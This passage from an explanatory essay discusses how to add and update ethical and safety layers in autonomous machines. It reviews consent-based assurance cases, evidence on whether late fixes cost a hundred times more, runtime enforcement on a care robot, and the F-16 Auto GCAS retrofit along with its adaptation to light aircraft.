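*Agent-centred Approach for Assuring Ethics in Dependable Service Systems* (Šljivo, Lisova and Afshar, 2017) concentrates on consent. It proposes a similar structured argument to show that users knew about every ethically challenging decision the system might make or enable. Each decision gets a grade from 0 to 6, with higher grades for decisions that users know less about or control less. If a car can switch off its own autopilot and the driver doesn't know this, the decision gets a 5. As evidence, a company could interview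 randomly chosen users to see whether they understood the consent form. But this protects only users, not people such as pedestrians, who never receive the form.

A company can finish a safety case after the machine enters service, or write one for a retrofit. But the retrofit team needs to know why the original engineers made their choices. If nobody recorded why the engineers chose a detector's sensitivity, the team can't tell whether changing it would remove a protection they had deliberately given someone.

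### Do late changes cost a hundred times more?

A common argument for building the layer in from the start is that mistakes become far more expensive to fix over time. The software engineer Barry Boehm reported this effect in 1976, and his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* popularized it with data from large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) gives the usual figures, from a later summary by Boehm and Victor Basili. Fixing a problem after delivery often costs about 100 times as much as fixing it during requirements and design, or about five times as much for small, non-critical systems.

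In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues found that nearly every citation of the effect led back to Boehm's book or related work. One widely reproduced kind of evidence was especially weak. A 2004 table listed nine sources for the rising cost, but only Boehm's book contained real project data, and several of the others used made-up examples.

Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, web applications and medical devices. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method in which developers log their working time by the minute and record when each defect arose and when they removed it. They estimated the time per defect by dividing the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects found there.

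The researchers found no consistent or substantial increase in fix times when teams caught mistakes later. The median time to fix a requirements mistake was 13 minutes if the team caught it in a requirements review, 10 minutes in the first code tests, 33 minutes when combining the parts and 24 minutes in tests of the whole system. Fix times varied so much that the researchers couldn't distinguish these differences from chance. The only clear increase was for planning mistakes, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in the first code tests. The data are compatible with late fixes taking two or three times as long, but not with a hundredfold increase before delivery.

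The study is weaker evidence about a driverless train, because its median project lasted 61 days and had six people, and its data stop before delivery. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies found steep increases even before delivery, so the effect should have been visible. That is a fair answer for ordinary software, but the cost of repeating an approval or recalling a fleet arises only after delivery. The researchers also didn't separate serious defects from trivial ones, and they leave open whether the effect persists in high-assurance or architecturally complex systems.

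They suggest distinguishing the basic design of such systems from the parts that can be revised later. An early mistake in an aircraft carrier's basic design may be too expensive to correct, but small teams can keep revising the radar displays and lift controls if the connections between the parts are well defined. They also cite a missile defence system with a million lines of code, where design changes took only about twice the effort of changes to the code and tests. Boehm attributed this to the developers' having removed the risks in the basic structure early.

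A single multiplier is misleading for a physical system, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a railway wants a new fire rule on 200 trains, and writing it takes five days. If the railway adds the rule after approval, it must also repeat 95 days of tests, so the late change takes 20 times as much work. Now suppose the rule also needs a new sensor, which takes half a day per train to fit in the factory and three days in service. The early change then takes 105 days and the late one 700, which is less than seven times as much. The multiplier has fallen, but the extra work has grown from 95 days to 595. A railway would do better to estimate the approval and installation work for each change than to rely on Boehm's figure or on the study by Menzies and colleagues.

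### What designers can't settle in advance

Early changes are cheaper, but that helps only if designers already know what they want. Waymo learned only from experience that its cars entered closed freeway lanes. Acceptable behaviour also depends on where a machine works. A car that puts its passengers first breaks German rules but may be legal elsewhere, so a manufacturer that sells in several countries needs to be able to change its cars' priorities.

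*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that some ethical choices should stay open while the machine operates. It uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, the fixed limits set by law and safety, and soft ethics, the choices left within those limits. In the paper's example, a drone that monitors the environment must always obey aviation rules, but how closely it may approach wildlife could depend on the season, and how much detail it may record could depend on whether people live nearby.

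They propose that the drone collect the preferences of the people affected, detect conflicts and negotiate a compromise. Designers would leave "empty slots" for these preferences in the drone's architecture and specify how it acquires and updates them, but not the preferences themselves. The drone would record the preferences and limits behind each decision so that an auditor could examine them. Although the preferences would come later, designers would still have to build the slots, the fixed limits and the recorder at the design stage.

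Autili and colleagues present a research agenda and have not built such a system. They acknowledge that negotiation might be slow or never reach agreement, and that some people affected can't take part. Someone might also manipulate the drone by giving it false preferences. Negotiation isn't feasible during a train fire. Passengers and railway staff could discuss beforehand how much risk to accept from driving on, but most of the choices in an emergency concern life and safety, which Autili and colleagues place among the fixed limits.

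### Correcting a finished robot while it runs

A more modest approach is to put a layer around a finished machine and let its owners revise the rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone et al., 2026) describes a layer built for a care robot that helps patients with diabetes exercise and follow a diet. The layer enforces nine SLEEC rules, which the researchers revised after interviewing four experts.

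The layer works in a loop. A monitor reads the robot's sensor data and converts it into the conditions used in the rules, so a temperature of 26°C or more becomes "too warm". An enforcer evaluates the rules and returns any action they require. An executor translates that action into tasks and sends them to the robot's own task manager, which runs them in place of its planned tasks once the robot reaches a stable state in which it can safely switch. The layer keeps a log, and an administrator can upload new rules while the robot is running.

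To test the layer, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 random combinations of conditions and worked out from the rules what the robot should do in each. They ran the tests on a small wheeled robot with simulated sensor readings, with the enforcer on a separate computer connected by wifi. The layer returned the expected action in all 750 tests. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 m in 104 milliseconds. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds on average, but the time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It stayed below 300 milliseconds for rule sets of up to about 300 clauses.

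The tests show that the layer applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules are good. One rule covers a patient who has stopped exercising:

- By default, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise.
- If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them.
- If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want to do.
- If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and calls a nurse.

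In this version of SLEEC, each exception applies only if all the earlier ones do too. A patient who completes every repetition and then feels chest pain would therefore get the next exercise instead of a nurse. A test that compared the robot's action with the rule would count this as correct. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they say the robot's main program, rather than the added layer, should handle severe physical problems.

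The layer also depends on what the robot's makers provided. It can read only the data the robot makes available and request only actions the robot can perform, and it needs a task manager that accepts outside orders. The researchers also demonstrated one rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot, but that version didn't yet support time limits. A machine that must brake within a fixed time would need those limits, along with proof that a lost wifi connection couldn't delay the order to brake.

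### A retrofit that saved pilots

The US Air Force has retrofitted hundreds of F-16 fighters with a layer that overrides the pilot. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, takes control when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground. Warnings alone had not prevented such crashes, because a pilot who is unconscious, disoriented or distracted may not respond.

The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, when the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the ground is no longer a threat. The pilot can override it.

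FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* lists the system's requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Preventing crashes is the system's lowest priority, although it is the reason the system exists. If the software can't confirm which way up the aircraft is, it does nothing, because pulling "up" might drive the aircraft into the ground. It also waits until a crash is imminent, because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing needless warnings above recovering the aircraft.

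Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crash-avoidance system that intervenes readily would prevent 95 per cent of crashes when switched on, but that 30 per cent of pilots switched it off. It would prevent about 67 per cent of crashes overall. If a version that intervenes less readily would prevent 90 per cent when switched on, and only 2 per cent of pilots switched it off, it would prevent about 88 per cent overall.

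The retrofit took nearly three decades of development before installation began in 2013. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, dates the technology to the mid-1980s, when the system worked on an experimental F-16 but needed more data storage than operational aircraft could provide. The Pentagon eventually adopted it because losing fewer aircraft would save money, and Defence Blog reported that more than 600 F-16s had the system by 2020. Some older F-16s also needed new hardware. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes work on a hybrid flight control computer that would let them run digital applications. The engineers did not have to change the airframe, engine or controls, because a fighter can already roll and climb steeply.

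AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, credits the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. That count is old, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in May 2026. The count also leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, but the FAA VAIL Project, which is developing similar software for other aircraft, reports that the F-16 had no such crash in more than eight years after installation. Together, the saves and the crash record are strong evidence that a late addition can work.

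Auto GCAS is simpler than most proposed ethical layers. It never has to choose between people, and its designers ordered its priorities on the assumption that a competent pilot is usually in control. Doing nothing when in doubt is sensible if a pilot is flying, but a driverless train has nobody to take over. If its ethical layer switches itself off, the train follows its default rule, which might be to stop in the tunnel. Designers who copy the F-16's priorities therefore need to make sure the machine's default behaviour is safe enough.

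### Moving the system to small aircraft

A light aircraft can't simply use the same system, because it climbs too weakly to rely on a single pull-up. According to FAA VAIL Project, slower aircraft need at least three escape manoeuvres (a climb straight ahead and climbing turns to the left and right) and software to choose between them. Designers can reuse the requirements for different aircraft, but the manoeuvres depend on how each aircraft flies.

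*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) sets out how a manufacturer could get such a system approved as an addition to an existing autopilot. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored the report but has not adopted it as policy. The report recommends keeping the new system separate from the part of the autopilot that limits its commands. If a faulty avoidance system then requested a dangerous manoeuvre, the autopilot would still move the controls only within its normal limits. The pilot would also need a way to disconnect the system immediately.

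These limits reduce the danger but don't remove it, since even a gentle turn can lead into a mountain. LeClair and colleagues accept a small chance that the system will cause a crash, and they borrow the risk ratio used for equipment that prevents mid-air collisions. This ratio is the risk of a collision when the equipment is in use divided by the risk without it. Suppose that 100 aircraft would hit the ground without the system, and that the system saves 90 of them but causes one new crash. Eleven aircraft then crash instead of 100, so the ratio is 0.11.

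That is a large improvement, but the people in the additional crash were safe before the system acted. Menon and Alexander would want this risk transfer justified. There is a good justification if everyone who flies benefits from the system and nobody can predict whom it will harm. The justification would be weaker if the extra crashes mainly involved pilots working in low mountain valleys, where LeClair and colleagues expect the system to have the most trouble.

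Their test flights also show why a system that works in military aircraft needs new evidence that it works in a different one. A research aircraft flew 53 times, for a total of 61.3 hours, with software derived from NASA's earlier work. The software kept the aircraft clear of terrain in re-creations of real accidents and rarely intervened unnecessarily, but the team found critical deficiencies in it.

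### What to fix early and what to update

Before the machine enters service, designers should build in anything that a later update can't install. This includes sensors, brakes, emergency power, exits and a physical way to disconnect the layer. They should also provide a recorder, as well as spare computing power and storage, the lack of which kept Auto GCAS out of service for years. The layer needs a documented connection through which it can read data and order actions, with limits on those actions that no update can remove. The machine also needs a safe default for when the layer is off or faulty.

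Thresholds, forecasts, maps and exception clauses can change later. The ranking of rules can also change, but a new ranking deserves more scrutiny than a corrected map because it may move risk from one group to another. An independent reviewer should approve any new ranking, and the manufacturer should update the safety case to record who gains and who faces more risk.

Before releasing any update, engineers should repeat the formal checks on the whole set of rules, not just the new ones. They should also run the old and new versions on recorded and simulated emergencies and compare the decisions. If the two versions differ in 40 cases out of 10,000, people can examine all 40. These emergencies should include every past failure, so that a new correction doesn't bring back an old fault.

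Each machine should accept only updates that it can verify came from the manufacturer, install them while it is safely stopped, and keep the previous version in case the new one fails. Releasing an update to a few machines first helps find faults in common situations but not in rare ones. If a railway has one tunnel fire every ten years, a one-year trial on a tenth of its trains has only about a 1 per cent chance of including a fire. For such emergencies, most of the evidence gathered before the update reaches the whole fleet has to come from the simulated cases.
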